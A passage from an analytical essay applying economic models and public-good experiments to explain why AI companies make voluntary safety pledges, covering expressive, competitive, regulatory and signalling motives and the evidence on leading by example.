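| 0.08 | 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 0.25 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 2.83 | 3.50 | −0.67 |
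| 1.00 | 4.00 | 7.00 | −3.00 |

If the company cared twice as much, so that a pledge earned 8√*x*, the best stringency would quadruple to about 0.33. The company would adopt the full safeguard only if a pledge earned at least 14√*x*, twice the loss of 7.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If esteem were proportional to stringency, the company would pledge the full safeguard when it earned more than 7 and nothing when it earned less. Costs that rise steeply with stringency would also make a modest pledge the best choice, whatever the motive. Self-respect may follow a different curve from public esteem. A founder who thinks the danger is grave may take little satisfaction in 8% of a safeguard, so strong conviction might lead to either a demanding pledge or none.

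The calculation also assumes that the company does what it promises. Suppose instead that it will have to carry out the pledge only with probability *p*, and that it faces no penalty if it doesn't. The expected loss falls to 7*px*, and the best stringency rises to (2/(7*p*))². When *p* is one half, the best stringency is about 0.33. When *p* is 2/7 (about 29%) or lower, the company promises the full safeguard.

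A company adopts a safety policy symbolically when it promises a lot but its daily practice stays much the same. This can happen without anyone lying. Executives may publish a policy they sincerely believe in but leave deadlines, budgets and bonuses unchanged, so that engineers have no more time for testing than before. Outsiders can read the policy but rarely see the practice, so a company can earn their esteem with the text alone. Self-respect is harder to earn this way, at least for those who know what the engineers are doing. When outsiders are the main audience, expressive motives can therefore lead a company to make small promises that it keeps or large ones that it neglects.

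### Why an altruist might hold back

Hahn and Ritz (2014), in *Optimal Altruism in Public Good Provision*, give a separate reason for a company to pledge modestly, even if it cares about everyone's welfare and wants no credit. In their model, as in Hoel's, each party does less when another does more, so an altruist should commit to less than its true preference.

In the earlier two-developer example, two selfish developers each did 4 units of safety effort, and when the first raised its effort to 6, the second cut back to 3. The first would choose 6 units if it cared about its rival's payoff as much as its own, yet their combined payoff rises only from 112 to 112.5. If the first commits to about 5.1 units instead, the rival does about 3.4 and the combined payoff rises to about 113.1. An altruist that cares equally about both payoffs therefore achieves more by acting as if it cared half as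 much about its rival's payoff as its own.

A less altruistic developer should hold back even more. The rival cuts back by half a unit for every unit the first developer adds. With these numbers, Hahn and Ritz's results imply that a developer that values its rival's payoff at less than half its own gains nothing by going above 4 units. An outside observer could not tell whether such a developer cared about others, because it would act like a selfish one. An altruistic rival can make matters worse. If the rival also gave both payoffs equal weight, it would cut back by two-thirds of a unit for every unit added, because it too cares about the total and sees that the total has risen.

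Hahn and Ritz find that the argument for holding back applies even when altruists also enjoy a warm glow, because they still want others to do more. It fails if a developer's extra effort leads rivals to add effort too, since the developer would then have reason to follow its true preference, or even exceed it. Like Hoel's, the argument therefore fits pledges to share safety research better than pledges to test models.

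### Can the theory be wrong?

Critics of the expressive approach complain that it can explain any act after the fact. Hamlin and Jennings acknowledge that many people find it ad hoc, and that no single account of what people express has won general acceptance. Hillman's interpretation of the voting experiments is an example of the problem. When students voted for charity even though their votes counted, contrary to the low-cost prediction, he concluded that this was "expressive generosity", in which people want to give and not merely to look as if they do. He may be right, but if expressive theory can explain both this result and the opposite one, neither tests the theory. The same could happen with AI if a pledge that required little sacrifice were treated as easy expression, and one that required a large sacrifice as proof of conviction.

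The best reply is to state in advance what the theory rules out and to use a test that can distinguish between the explanations. *The Brennan–Lomasky Test of Expressive Voting* (2018) examines a test that relies on the "multi-billionfold" rise in the chance of casting the deciding vote when a presidential election is more closely contested. According to the paper's subtitle, such differences can be meaningless. A chance can grow a billionfold and still be too small to affect anyone's decision.

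If an AI company's leaders value a safety pledge for its own sake, a rival's refusal to follow doesn't make it less valuable to them. A company that drops its promise for that reason alone probably had another motive, unless the refusal also made the promise more expensive to keep. Public esteem can't explain a safeguard that a company adopts without telling anyone, although self-respect can.

A purely expressive pledger also wouldn't care whether the pledge worked. Hillman describes a traveller who buys trinkets from a child who should be in school, even after hearing that the purchase will encourage her parents to keep her out. Unlike the traveller, a company that changes a pledge because it has learned that the pledge does little for safety is responding to consequences. Anthropic's argument that pausing alone would mainly change who leads is also about consequences, so its reasoning can't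 be purely expressive.

The low-cost version of the theory is the easiest to refute because it implies that companies will weaken or abandon their pledges as the cost rises. If a company kept an expensive promise and gained nothing in sales, hiring, finance, regulation or rivals' behaviour, the low-cost version would be wrong and strong conviction would be the more likely explanation. It would be hard to show that the company gained nothing, because esteem that satisfies a founder may also attract customers and recruits.

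## Competitive motives: models of pledging for advantage

Even if no rival matches its pledge and its leaders take no satisfaction in pledging, a company can still gain from a pledge if *s*, the competitive gain, is at least 7. Most theories about the source of such a gain concern polluting industries, where companies often do more than the law requires, which economists call overcompliance. *On the Emergence of Overcompliance with Endogenous Environmental Standards and Patronising Consumers* (Lambertini and Tampieri, 2012) lists three explanations for it: customers may reward clean companies, companies may hope to prevent a stricter law, or they may hope to bring one about because it would hurt their rivals more. A pledge may also attract staff and investors.

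### Customers who will pay for safety

*Toward a theoretical model of voluntary overcompliance* (Arora and Gangopadhyay, 1995) describes two firms whose customers care about the environment to different degrees. One firm may exceed the legal standard because a cleaner product lets it avoid a price war.

Lambertini and Tampieri's version of the model is easy to adapt to AI. Two developers sell AI models that cost nothing to run, and each customer values a model at its safety level multiplied by how much that customer cares about safety. Demand totals seven units, spread evenly across customers whose concern for safety ranges from 0 to 7. If one developer's model has a safety level of 2 and its rival's has a level of 1, the safer developer charges 4, sells 4 units and earns 16, while the rival charges 1, sells 2 units and earns 2. The least concerned customers buy nothing. If both models were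 equally safe, the developers would undercut each other until the price reached zero. The safer developer therefore gains from its extra safety as long as that safety costs less than 16.

Neither developer wants the rival to match the careful developer's safety level. If the rival raised its level to 1.5, the careful developer's earnings would drop to about 9. Even if safety were free, the rival would earn the most at four-sevenths of the careful developer's level. Unlike a developer that pledges to set an example, one that pledges to stand out therefore hopes its rivals won't match it. Each rival that does adds to everyone's safety but reduces *s*.

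This result depends on how companies compete. Lambertini and Tampieri find that when firms compete by choosing how much to produce, both may exceed the standard, because competition is less fierce and they have less need to differ. A pledge that restricts output can even increase profits. Breton, Crettez and Hayek (2021), in *Corporate Social Responsibility, Profits, and Welfare in a Duopolistic Market*, assume that customers will pay more to a firm with a social objective and that the objective makes the firm produce less. They find that adopting such an objective is generally profitable and can lead to both lower output and higher profits.

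All these models assume that customers can recognise safety and will pay for it. A hospital may well pay more for an AI system that doesn't leak patient records. But testing whether an AI system could help someone make a biological weapon mostly protects people who aren't customers. A customer who pays extra for that testing faces the same free-rider problem as the developer, and probably pays to express their values, as people do when they vote.

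### Doing just enough to prevent a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models consumers who can get a law passed only by organising, which is expensive. Companies can discourage them from organising by acting voluntarily first, which makes consumers better off. In most economic models, by contrast, a company keeps a competitor out of its market by making entry less rewarding.

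Suppose a law worth 75 to the public would require each of five developers to adopt a safeguard costing 10. A campaign for the law costs 30 and is certain to succeed, so its supporters would gain 45. If the developers voluntarily adopt a fraction *x* of the safeguard, the law would add only 75(1 − *x*), and the campaign stops being worthwhile when *x* reaches 0.6. Each developer then pays 6 instead of 10. The public gets 45 without a campaign, so the law's supporters are no worse off than if they had campaigned.

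If the campaign had only a 50% chance of success, the developers could prevent it by adopting a fifth of the safeguard. They would pay 2 each instead of an expected 5, and the public would gain 15 instead of an expected 7.5 after the cost of campaigning. Both sides can benefit from a pledge that prevents a law, but the public may lose later. If people lose interest and a campaign that was certain to succeed becomes twice as expensive, the developers can cut their voluntary effort from 0.6 to 0.2, whereas a law would have stayed in force.

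The developers also have a free-rider problem, because a developer that pledges nothing still benefits if the law is avoided. In the example, if one developer alone adopted the full safeguard, the industry average would rise to only 0.2 and the campaign would go ahead. Forestalling regulation is therefore more likely to explain a pledge by the whole industry than one by a single company. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which modest voluntary programmes reduced demand for stricter rules, most strongly when every company joined.

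### Raising rivals' costs

A company might instead want a strict law if its rivals would find it harder to comply. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) models a dominant firm that sets the market price and many small firms that follow it. If something raises the small firms' costs, they produce less, and the dominant firm can charge more or sell more. It certainly gains if the price it can charge for its existing output rises by more than its own average cost.

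If the cost of producing one more unit rises by *m* for the small firms, that price rises by

*m* / (1 + *ε* / (*η*(1 − *σ*)))

*ε* is how strongly customers respond to price, *η* is how strongly the small firms' output responds to price, and *σ* is the dominant firm's market share. If *σ* is 60%, *ε* is 0.8 and *η* is 2, the price rises by half of *m*. A safety standard that costs small firms 4 per unit would then benefit the dominant firm if it cost that firm less than 2 per unit. A firm that already meets the standard pays nothing more. Salop and Scheffman note that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while being "virtually costless" to the firm that benefits. But if customers would leave at the slightest price increase, the price could not rise and the dominant firm would gain nothing.

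Companies can also hurt rivals by selling at a loss until those rivals leave the market, but this means losing money immediately in the hope of profits later. Hviid and Olczak explain in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that raising rivals' costs can be profitable in the short run, even if no rival leaves. This makes it a more credible threat than selling at a loss.

The formula may not fit AI well, because it concerns the cost of serving one more customer. Testing a model for dangerous abilities costs roughly the same whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million. Compulsory testing would therefore barely affect the price a small developer charges for one more unit, but it could make the whole business unprofitable. Salop and Scheffman also recognize that a large enough rise in average costs can drive small firms out or deter new ones from entering. They expect higher prices to hurt customers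 in most cases. Their model doesn't include disasters, so it can't show whether a safety standard would be worth the higher prices.

A pledge raises rivals' costs only if it leads to a law, or at least to a requirement that large customers impose on every supplier. Denicolò (2008) models one way this could happen. The government doesn't know how expensive a stricter standard would be, so a company exceeds the current one to show that the cost is low. The government then tightens the standard, which hurts less efficient rivals.

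A company with this motive should welcome a bill that makes its own pledge compulsory, whereas a company trying to forestall regulation should oppose the bill or at least ask for something weaker. But support for a bill doesn't prove that a company wants to hurt its rivals, because a company that only wanted them to be safer would support it too.

### Recruits and investors who cannot see inside

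A developer can also gain from employees who care about safety. The economists Jean-Etienne de Bettignies and David Robinson argue that firms can profit by letting socially responsible employees correct social ills, because the firms keep part of the value this creates. For example, an engineer who values working on safety at $50,000 a year might accept $30,000 less in pay to do it. De Bettignies and Robinson add that some firms may lobby for bad rules, because they can then profit from being good citizens despite those rules.

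Recruits usually can't tell how careful a company is before they join, and every company would like them to think it is careful. Suppose a reputation for care is worth 6 to a developer in cheaper hiring and finance. Keeping a pledge to adopt a full safeguard would cost a careless developer 10 but a careful one only 4, because the careful one would do much of the work anyway. If both pledge half of the safeguard, the careless developer pays 5 to gain 6, so recruits learn nothing from the pledge. If the careful developer pledges 0.6 of the safeguard, matching it would cost the careless one 6, as much as the reputation is worth, so imitation is no longer worthwhile. The careful developer pays 2.4 and comes out 3.6 ahead.

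At that level the pledge is a costly signal. The careful developer has no reason to promise more, because 0.6 is enough to set it apart. This is another explanation for modest pledges, but unlike the desire for esteem, it also implies a minimum, because a smaller pledge would cost money without distinguishing the developer. If a safeguard costs both kinds of developer the same, recruits can't use any pledge to tell them apart.

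The calculation assumes that a careless developer would have to keep its promise. If it can publish the same text and ignore it, the pledge is cheap talk, a statement anyone can make without expense or commitment. Suppose that a developer caught doing this would lose its 6 in goodwill and another 4 through lawsuits and resignations. If the probability of being caught is *p*, the expected gain from a false pledge is 6 − 10*p*, which is positive when *p* is below 60%. Letting in outside inspectors can therefore be a better signal than promising a stricter safeguard, because inspection is much riskier for a company ignoring its pledge than for one keeping it.

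Cheap talk can still be informative if lying would hurt the speaker. A careless developer that attracts safety-minded engineers may end up with employees who object to its product launches or complain in public. If that harm outweighs the value of their skills, the developer will prefer not to attract them, so recruits can believe a company that says it often delays launches. They have less reason to believe a company that merely says it cares about safety, since that claim puts off almost nobody.

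Investors may react differently. They might see a safety pledge as protection against a disaster or a ban, or as a sign that products will come out late, in which case *s* would be negative. An investor who owned equal shares of all five developers in the original example would want them all to pay for the safeguard, while one who owned shares in only one developer would want that developer to free-ride.

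### How shame can bind a company

Even without a law, a promise can affect behaviour if breaking it is embarrassing enough. In *Shaming Paris*, Melnick and Smith (2025) model the climate pledges that countries make under the Paris Agreement. In the model, a government sets a target, an election follows, and the winner decides how much effort to make. Other countries then estimate that effort and shame the government if it appears to have missed the target.

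In the simplest case, outsiders can see exactly what the government did. Suppose a government that makes an effort of *a* receives a payoff of *a* − *a*². Without a pledge, it would choose an effort of 0.5. Being shamed lowers its payoff by 1. If it breaks its pledge, it does best by returning to 0.5.

| Pledge | Payoff if kept | Payoff if broken | Actual effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | Not applicable | 0.5 |
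| 1.0 | 0 | −0.75 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | −0.75 | −0.75 | 1.5 |
| 2.0 | −2.00 | −0.75 | 0.5 |

A pledge can therefore triple this government's effort, but a pledge of 2 achieves no more than no pledge. In general, if the cost of effort is *λa*²/2 and the cost of shame is *σ* (which no longer stands for market share), a government will keep any pledge up to (1 + √(2*λσ*))/*λ*. In this example, *λ* is 2 and *σ* is 1, so the limit is 1.5. If *σ* were 4, the limit would be 2.5.

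The sudden drop depends on the assumption that missing a target by a little is as shameful as missing it by a lot. If shame grew with the shortfall, a government that couldn't reach 2 would still have a reason to do more than 0.5.

Shame explains why a government might keep a pledge but not why it would make one, since this government would be best off with a pledge of 0.5 or less. A government might pledge more to constrain its successor. A Green party with lower costs might prefer an effort of 1. If it expects to lose the election, it can pledge 1 beforehand, and the Brown party in the table will keep that pledge to avoid being shamed. Similarly, a founder who worries about the next chief executive might publish a safety policy that would be embarrassing to abandon.

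The other, less admirable reason is to put a rival that would keep the pledge at a disadvantage. With these numbers, the Green party would keep any pledge up to about 2.4. A Brown party that mainly wants to win the election can pledge 2.4 with no intention of keeping it. Voters know that only the Green party would keep the pledge and impose its cost on them, so more of them vote Brown. In AI, a careless developer might support a demanding joint pledge because it expects conscientious rivals to keep it and fall behind. The analogy is loose, because the parties compete for voters who dislike the cost of the policy, while developers compete for customers and staff who may like a safety policy.

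Often one person makes a pledge and another has to keep it. Melnick and Smith cite Boris Johnson, who as prime minister committed Britain in December 2020 to cutting emissions by at least 68% by 2030 compared with 1990. Less than three years later Rishi Sunak, a prime minister from the same party, postponed the end of sales of new petrol and diesel cars. In their model, the winner of the election can break the pledge but can't change it. But a company can usually rewrite its policy before it fails to meet it, so the threat of shame constrains it only if people also notice the rewriting and object. Exit clauses and vague wording reduce the risk of shame further.

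A company may choose to expose itself to shame so that recruits will believe its pledge. Suppose it would gain 8 if recruits believed the pledge, lose 7 by keeping it, and lose 3 through the shame of breaking it. After gaining the 8, the company would do better to break the pledge. Recruits who foresee this won't believe the pledge, so the company gains nothing. If the company would lose more than 7 by breaking the pledge, recruits could believe it and the company would end up 1 ahead. Precise deadlines and published test results make a broken pledge easier to spot, so they can be in a company's own interest.

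### Real safety, or only the visible part

A selfish motive doesn't make a safeguard less effective. Maxwell and colleagues found that companies actually reduced their releases of toxic chemicals, rather than just making announcements, when the threat of regulation grew. However, they measured the threat by membership of conservation groups, whose members may also be more demanding customers, so pressure from customers could explain part of the reduction. Competitive motives may also last longer than personal conviction, because a new chief executive who doesn't care about safety still has to sell products and hire engineers.

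The main objection is that a company seeking an advantage has no reason to adopt safeguards its audience can't see. Suppose two safeguards cost 4 each. One is easy to advertise, brings in 5 in sales and is worth 3 to the public. The other is hidden, brings in nothing and is worth 20 to the public. A company interested only in advantage will adopt the first and skip the second. If both need the same engineers, a stronger market for visible safety could make the public worse off, because a company that used to work on the hidden safeguard might move its engineers to the visible one.

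How serious this is depends on the audience. Customers may see only a published report, but employees know how the tests were run and whether managers ignored the results. A pledge meant to keep employees should therefore have more substance than one meant for the public, and outside evaluators with good access can extend this effect. None of these audiences can reward a company for preventing a danger nobody has recognised yet. Competition also doesn't reliably reward precautions against very rare disasters, since a careless company may look as safe as a careful one for years.

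### What each explanation predicts

Direct self-protection is the simplest of the five explanations compared here. A safeguard such as guarding model weights is worth more to the company than it costs, so the company has reason to adopt it whether or not it announces a pledge.

A company can have several motives at once, and the explanations overlap, so a single feature of a pledge will rarely show why the company made it. The company's behavior after rivals refuse to follow may reveal more than the original announcement, because by then it knows what it will lose by acting alone. The predictions below are for a company with only one motive.

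| Explanation | Expected cost | Verifiability | Conditions | Timing | If rivals do not follow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hope of matching | Can be high, especially if the aim is to convince rivals of a danger | High, because rivals need to check | Depends on rivals or has an exit clause; unconditional if meant as a signal to them | Before rivals decide or negotiations begin | Weakens the pledge, drops it or makes it conditional |
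| Expression | Low, unless conviction is strong | Low if public esteem is enough; insiders' knowledge matters for self-respect | None that depend on rivals | When people with these values are in charge, or when the cost is far off | Keeps the pledge, unless being alone makes it more expensive |
| Market advantage | Less than the gain in sales, hiring or finance, but enough to deter imitators | High for the audience being courted, low elsewhere | None that require rivals to match | Around product launches, recruitment drives or funding rounds | Keeps the pledge and advertises the difference; drops it if customers or investors leave |
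| Influence on regulation | Just enough to prevent a law, or low for the company and high for rivals | Enough to satisfy lawmakers, or precise enough to copy into law | To prevent a law, industry-wide and lasting while the threat does; to bring one about, no need for others to join | When a law is likely or lawmakers are drafting one | Presses rivals to join, or asks for a law that compels them |
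| Direct self-protection | Less than the company's own benefit | Unimportant; the company may act in secret | Depends on the company's own risk, not on rivals | When the company discovers a threat to itself | Keeps the safeguard |

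## Experiments on leading, promising and pledging

The strategic models differ mainly in *k*, the number of rivals that adopt a safeguard because one developer went first. Researchers can't determine *k* from industry records, because nobody can observe what the rivals would have done if the first company had held back. An experimenter can get closer to measuring this kind of effect by letting one person act first in some groups but not in others, and comparing the groups.

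Most of these experiments use a public-good game. Each player gets some tokens, chooses how many to put into a pool, and keeps the rest. A token in the pool pays a fraction of its value to every member of the group, including the player who gave it, so giving helps the group but leaves the giver worse off. The five-developer example is a game of this kind, where each token in the pool pays each developer 0.3 of its value.

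### How far followers match a leader

Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2007), in *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games*, tested Hermalin's theory that a leader's sacrifice reveals what the leader knows. They divided 192 students at the University of Nottingham into leaders and followers, who played 18 rounds in pairs with changing partners. In each round, a player could either take 40 pence or choose a shared option that paid both players the same amount, which was equally likely to be 0, 30 or 60 pence.

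Choosing the shared option is in both players' interest when it pays 60 pence and in neither's when it pays 0. When it pays 30 pence, choosing it costs a player 10 pence and gives the partner 30, which creates a free-rider problem. The leader always knew the amount. In some sessions the follower knew it too, and in some the follower saw the leader's choice before choosing. The table shows how often players chose the shared option when it paid 30 pence.

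| Player | Leader's choice hidden | Leader's choice visible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader, when only the leader knows the amount | 15% | 75% |
| Follower, when only the leader knows the amount | 29% | 64% |
| Leader, when both know the amount | 16% | 27% |
| Follower, when both know the amount | 27% | 9% |

When only the leader knew the amount, followers copied 81% of the leaders' contributions across all three amounts, and total contributions were about 50% higher than when the leader's choice was hidden. Leading by example also raised average earnings, from £10.10 to £11.70 for leaders and from £10.40 to £12.30 for followers.

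When both players knew that the shared option paid 30 pence, followers copied only a third of the leaders' contributions. A leader loses 10 pence by contributing and gets 30 back if the follower does the same, so at that rate the leader just breaks even. Followers never contributed when the leader hadn't, and since most leaders held back, followers contributed less than when they couldn't see the leader's choice. Overall, letting followers see that choice had no significant effect on contributions or earnings. Potters and colleagues conclude that leaders in their experiment succeeded by conveying information, not by making followers feel obliged to return a favour.

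Followers matched contributions in large part because they didn't know what the shared option paid. A follower who saw a contribution couldn't tell whether the option paid 30 or 60 pence, but the average of 45 was more than the 40 they could keep. When it actually paid 30, the follower would have earned more by keeping the 40. A pledge that requires a large sacrifice might similarly persuade an AI developer that knows little about a danger, but a rival that has run similar tests on its own models is more like the informed follower. If each of the four rivals in the five-developer example matched a pledge one time in three, the first developer could expect to recover only 4 of the 7 it lost by pledging.

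Other experiments suggest that followers match leaders more closely. *Leading-by-Example* (Eisenkopf and Kölpin, 2021) pooled data from 14 experiments in which the experimenters picked leaders at random and groups of three to six people stayed together for 10 to 20 rounds. Players in groups without a leader gave 38% of their tokens. In groups with a leader, leaders gave 60% and followers gave 48%. For each extra token a leader gave, followers gave about 0.7 more.

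The leaders ended up with less than the followers because they gave more and everyone receives the same amount from the pool. In a typical game with four players, 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4 per token, these averages would leave the leader with 24.3 tokens and each follower with 26.7. Without a leader, everyone would have about 24.5. Having a leader therefore increases the group's total, but only the followers benefit.

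The 0.7 figure probably overstates how much followers respond to the leader. Leaders can see how much their group gave in earlier rounds and may give more in a generous group, which would make leaders' and followers' contributions rise together even if neither causes the other. A cruder comparison avoids this problem. Leaders gave about 22 percentage points more than players in leaderless groups, and followers gave about 10 points more, which implies a matching rate of a little under 0.5. This estimate is only approximate because three of the experiments had no leaderless groups. In the five-developer example, a developer that goes first needs an average matching rate of about 0.58 to break even, so it would gain at 0.7 but lose at 0.5.

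Both figures are higher than the one-third that Potters and colleagues found among informed followers. One likely reason is that players in the Potters study kept changing partners, whereas followers in a lasting group may give more to keep the leader giving. Frontier developers deal with the same few rivals year after year, so lasting groups are the better comparison in this respect. In one of Eisenkopf and Kölpin's estimates, followers also respond less in larger groups, giving about 0.75 tokens for each extra token from the leader in groups of three and 0.54 in groups of six.

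Gächter and Renner (2014) found in *Leaders as Role Models for the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* that followers predict what the group will do based more on what other followers did before than on what the leader is doing now. A leader therefore struggles to restore cooperation once it has broken down. If AI companies behave similarly, Google may care more about whether OpenAI and Meta kept their earlier promises than about Anthropic's newest one.

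Pessimism about others can make this worse. *What Drives Inaction on Climate Change?* (Fallucchi, Fares and Manzoni, 2025) reviews evidence that people often underestimate how willing others are to cooperate, because efforts to cut emissions are hard to see. Conditional cooperators then do little because they expect little from others, which confirms the expectation. A visible pledge could help correct this mistake. It would help less with the motivated misperception that the paper also describes, in which people discount evidence that would oblige them to act. A company that doesn't want to delay a product has a motive to believe that its rivals won't delay theirs.

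### Who volunteers to go first

Experimenters usually appoint the leader, whereas an AI company has to choose to go first. Güth, Levati and colleagues (2006), in *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments*, found that appointed leaders raised contributions, especially if they could also exclude members from the group. An AI developer that goes first has no such power over its rivals. When groups had to choose their own leader, only a minority did so, even though groups with leaders did much better. Leaders tend to earn less than followers, so each member would like somebody else to lead, which is another free-rider problem.

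Dannenberg (2015), in *Leading by example versus leading by words in voluntary contribution experiments*, let players lead either by contributing before the others or by announcing a non-binding pledge before everyone contributed at the same time. Few chose to contribute first, and most either chose to pledge or didn't want to lead at all. This fits the modesty of most AI pledges, because players mostly avoided the more demanding way to lead.

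The few players who chose to lead by example were unusually cooperative. But Dannenberg also found that players gave more when they had to lead by example, so the role itself changed behaviour. We therefore can't attribute everything a pioneering company does to its values, or assume that any other company would have done the same in its position.

According to Eisenkopf and Kölpin, two earlier studies found that leaders give almost exactly what they believe their followers will give. People who gave only to express their generosity would have no reason to do this. The finding fits better with leaders who hope followers will match their gift, or who dislike giving more than everyone else. However, an experimenter assigned these leaders to the role, and volunteers may be different.

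Leading is harder when some group members benefit more than others. In *Leading by example in a public goods experiment with benefit heterogeneity*, Yu and Kocher (2020) studied 236 participants in Munich, who played ten rounds in groups of four with 20 tokens each per round. For every token put into a shared pool, two members each received 0.4 and the other two each received 0.8. Leaders had only a small effect on contributions, whether the experimenters picked them or they volunteered. Volunteers with the lower return did get others to give more, but followers exploited them by giving much less than they did, and members with the lower return volunteered less often over time.

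Yu and Kocher also found that when the leader had a high return, followers with a low return gave less than followers with a high return. The low-return followers seem to have thought that those who gain more should give more. Similarly, if an AI company believes that a pledge will bring more sales and better hires to a rival with a reputation for safety, it may see no reason to make the same sacrifice without the same reward.

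### Words against deeds

Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much a non-binding promise achieves. In Dannenberg's experiment, contributing first raised cooperation significantly, while leading by words had only small effects. *Words versus actions as a means to influence cooperation* (Pogrebna, Krantz and colleagues, 2011) found that a non-binding announcement raised contributions about as much as a binding commitment. Leaders systematically announced more than they were willing to commit to, and the other participants tended to give more in response to these larger figures. A leader who exaggerates can therefore attract more followers than one bound by a smaller offer, at least for a while.

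Koukoumelis, Levati and Weisser (2009), in *Leading by Words*, also found that contributions changed substantially when one player could send a message to the others, and that even a single message had a lasting effect. A message may work better than a bare number because it can explain why cooperation makes sense as well as state an intention. Amodei's essays are closer to such a message than a list of commitments is.

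Whether people believe a promise may depend on the record of whoever makes it. Goeschl and Soldà (2023), in *(Un)Trustworthy Pledges and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, tested this online with 795 participants. In the first part, some participants could promise to choose an option that was good for a partner. They earned 50 cents if they kept the promise and up to 100 cents if they broke it. Each of them then shared a pool of 60 tokens with two new people. Every player could withdraw up to 20 tokens per round, for five rounds. A withdrawn token paid 10 cents to the person who took it, while a token left in the pool paid 5 cents to each of the three. Each player would get $2 in a round if everyone took the maximum and $3 if nobody took anything.

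Before each round, the players announced how much they intended to take. Some groups also learned whether the third member had kept the earlier promise. When the other two members knew that this person had kept it, they cooperated substantially more from the first round. They also responded more cooperatively to the same pledge if it came from a known promise-keeper. But those who learned that the person had broken the promise didn't cooperate less than people who knew nothing about it.

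So a company that keeps even modest pledges may build a record that makes rivals take a bigger pledge more seriously. The result also suggests that rivals may treat a known promise-breaker no worse than a stranger. If so, the shame that is supposed to hold companies to their word has to come from others, such as employees, customers or the press.

### Pledges that nobody enforces

In the leadership experiments, one person acts or speaks first, whereas in the Seoul commitments a group of companies agreed to make pledges and each chose its own thresholds. This resembles what climate researchers call pledge-and-review, in which countries set their own targets and others then comment on their performance.

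*Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim, 2025) tested such agreements with 371 participants at the National University of Singapore. They played a public-bads game, in which players create a shared harm instead of a shared benefit. In groups of three, each player chose an output between 0 and 40 units and earned 12 points per unit. Output also created a risk of disaster, calculated by dividing the group's total output by 100 and squaring the result, so a total of 60 gave a risk of 0.6², or 36%. Disaster was drawn separately for each player and wiped out that player's earnings for the round.

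If all three players considered only their own earnings, each would produce 25.8 units and the risk would be 60%. The group would do best if each produced 19.2 units, which would lower the risk to 33% and raise each player's expected earnings from about 124 points to 154.

After three ordinary rounds, most groups played the remaining 15 under some form of agreement. In the pledge treatments, players proposed limits on their own output and voted on the whole set of proposals. If a majority approved, each player decided whether to join. Some groups had no penalties, while in others players who joined lost 8 points for every unit they produced above their pledge. In some groups, players also rated one another, and the player with the best reputation at the end had a tree planted in their name.

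| Arrangement | Share who joined | Average pledge | Pledges below the player's earlier output | Pledges kept | Average output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No agreement | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | 23.5 |
| Pledges only | 85% | 25.4 | 33% | 90% | 23.6 |
| Pledges and fines | 80% | 26.3 | 19% | 98% | 24.0 |
| Pledges and ratings | 89% | 25.7 | 16% | 94% | 23.5 |
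| Pledges, fines and ratings | 67% | 26.0 | 13% | 96% | 23.6 |

The agreements didn't reduce output, although participation and compliance were high. The average pledge was close to what a selfish player would produce and higher than what players without an agreement produced, so most players could keep their promises without changing their behavior.

The fines made players more likely to keep their pledges, but they didn't make the pledges more ambitious. If everyone had joined and pledged enough, the fines would have made it in each player's interest to do what was best for the group. Players avoided the fines by setting high limits or not joining. California's law on safety frameworks prevents developers from staying out, but not from setting high limits.

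The ratings didn't help either. Players gave better ratings to those who produced less, but not to those who made more ambitious pledges. In groups without fines, players with less ambitious pledges received more points. This is some evidence against the theory that companies pledge because announcements earn esteem. But the players saw one another's output after every round, and pledges may earn esteem only when people can't observe what the pledger does. The public mostly sees an AI company's announcements and knows much less about what happens inside the company.

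Del Ponte and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg with a similar result. Players first proposed a group target, then pledged individually, and finally decided how much to contribute to a public good. Some groups could grade their members at various stages, but the grading had no significant effect on contributions.

Stricter conditions can work better. In an experiment by Cherry and McEvoy, which Del Ponte and colleagues also review, players paid deposits that they would lose if they didn't contribute. Contributions rose significantly when the agreement took effect only if every member joined. This supports the case for conditional pledges, but the players also faced an automatic penalty. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal included the condition and asked for verification, but no company had put down a deposit.

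The experiment on a uniform carbon price found evidence that a single shared commitment works better than self-chosen ones. Del Ponte and colleagues point out that it included no groups without commitments. Its results therefore show which type of commitment does better, but not how much either type improves on having none.

### What the public asks for

Surveys can test whether people want their own side to act alone. *Unilateral or reciprocal climate policy?* (2016) reports a survey experiment in China, the world's largest emitter of greenhouse gases, that found strong and robust support for cutting emissions unilaterally. Citizens might have been expected to support costly cuts only if other countries made them too, since governments had insisted for years on sharing the burden fairly.

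This is encouraging for a company that wants to pledge first, since its customers and staff may not care whether rivals follow. But respondents give up nothing by supporting a policy in a survey, so their answers, like votes, could be expressive. A customer who approves of a lone safety pledge may still switch to a competitor whose model is better or arrives sooner.

People may also reward moderation. Del Ponte and colleagues cite a study by Tingley and Tomz, who found that Americans preferred climate pledges that neither over-promise nor under-promise. If the public judges AI companies the same way, a very demanding pledge could earn less goodwill than a credible moderate one. Companies would then have a reason to hold back even if the stricter safeguard were no burden to them.

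*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* adds a political reason for making voluntary pledges. In its experiments, modest voluntary programmes were enough to weaken public demand for stricter rules. The experiments can't show how often companies act for this reason, but they show that the strategy could work on the public, which the model of forestalling regulation had to assume.

### From small sums to billions

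Participants earned only small sums, averaging £11.52 in the Nottingham experiment, about €13.70 in Munich and 10.70 Singapore dollars in Singapore. A student who follows a leader out of fairness gives up a few pence per round, while the directors of an AI company may have to give up a product launch and also have obligations to investors. In the voting experiments that Hillman reviewed, self-interest was clearest when the stakes were highest, and matching a leader out of fairness alone may also decline as the stakes rise.

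On the other hand, companies have reasons to cooperate that most students in these games lacked. The students were usually anonymous, and in most of the games they met for no more than 20 rounds. AI developers know who broke a promise and expect to deal with one another for years. They can also explain themselves at length, hire inspectors and earn customers' trust. Most of these games deliberately leave out such rewards, so they can test whether people match one another but not how much a company gains from its reputation.

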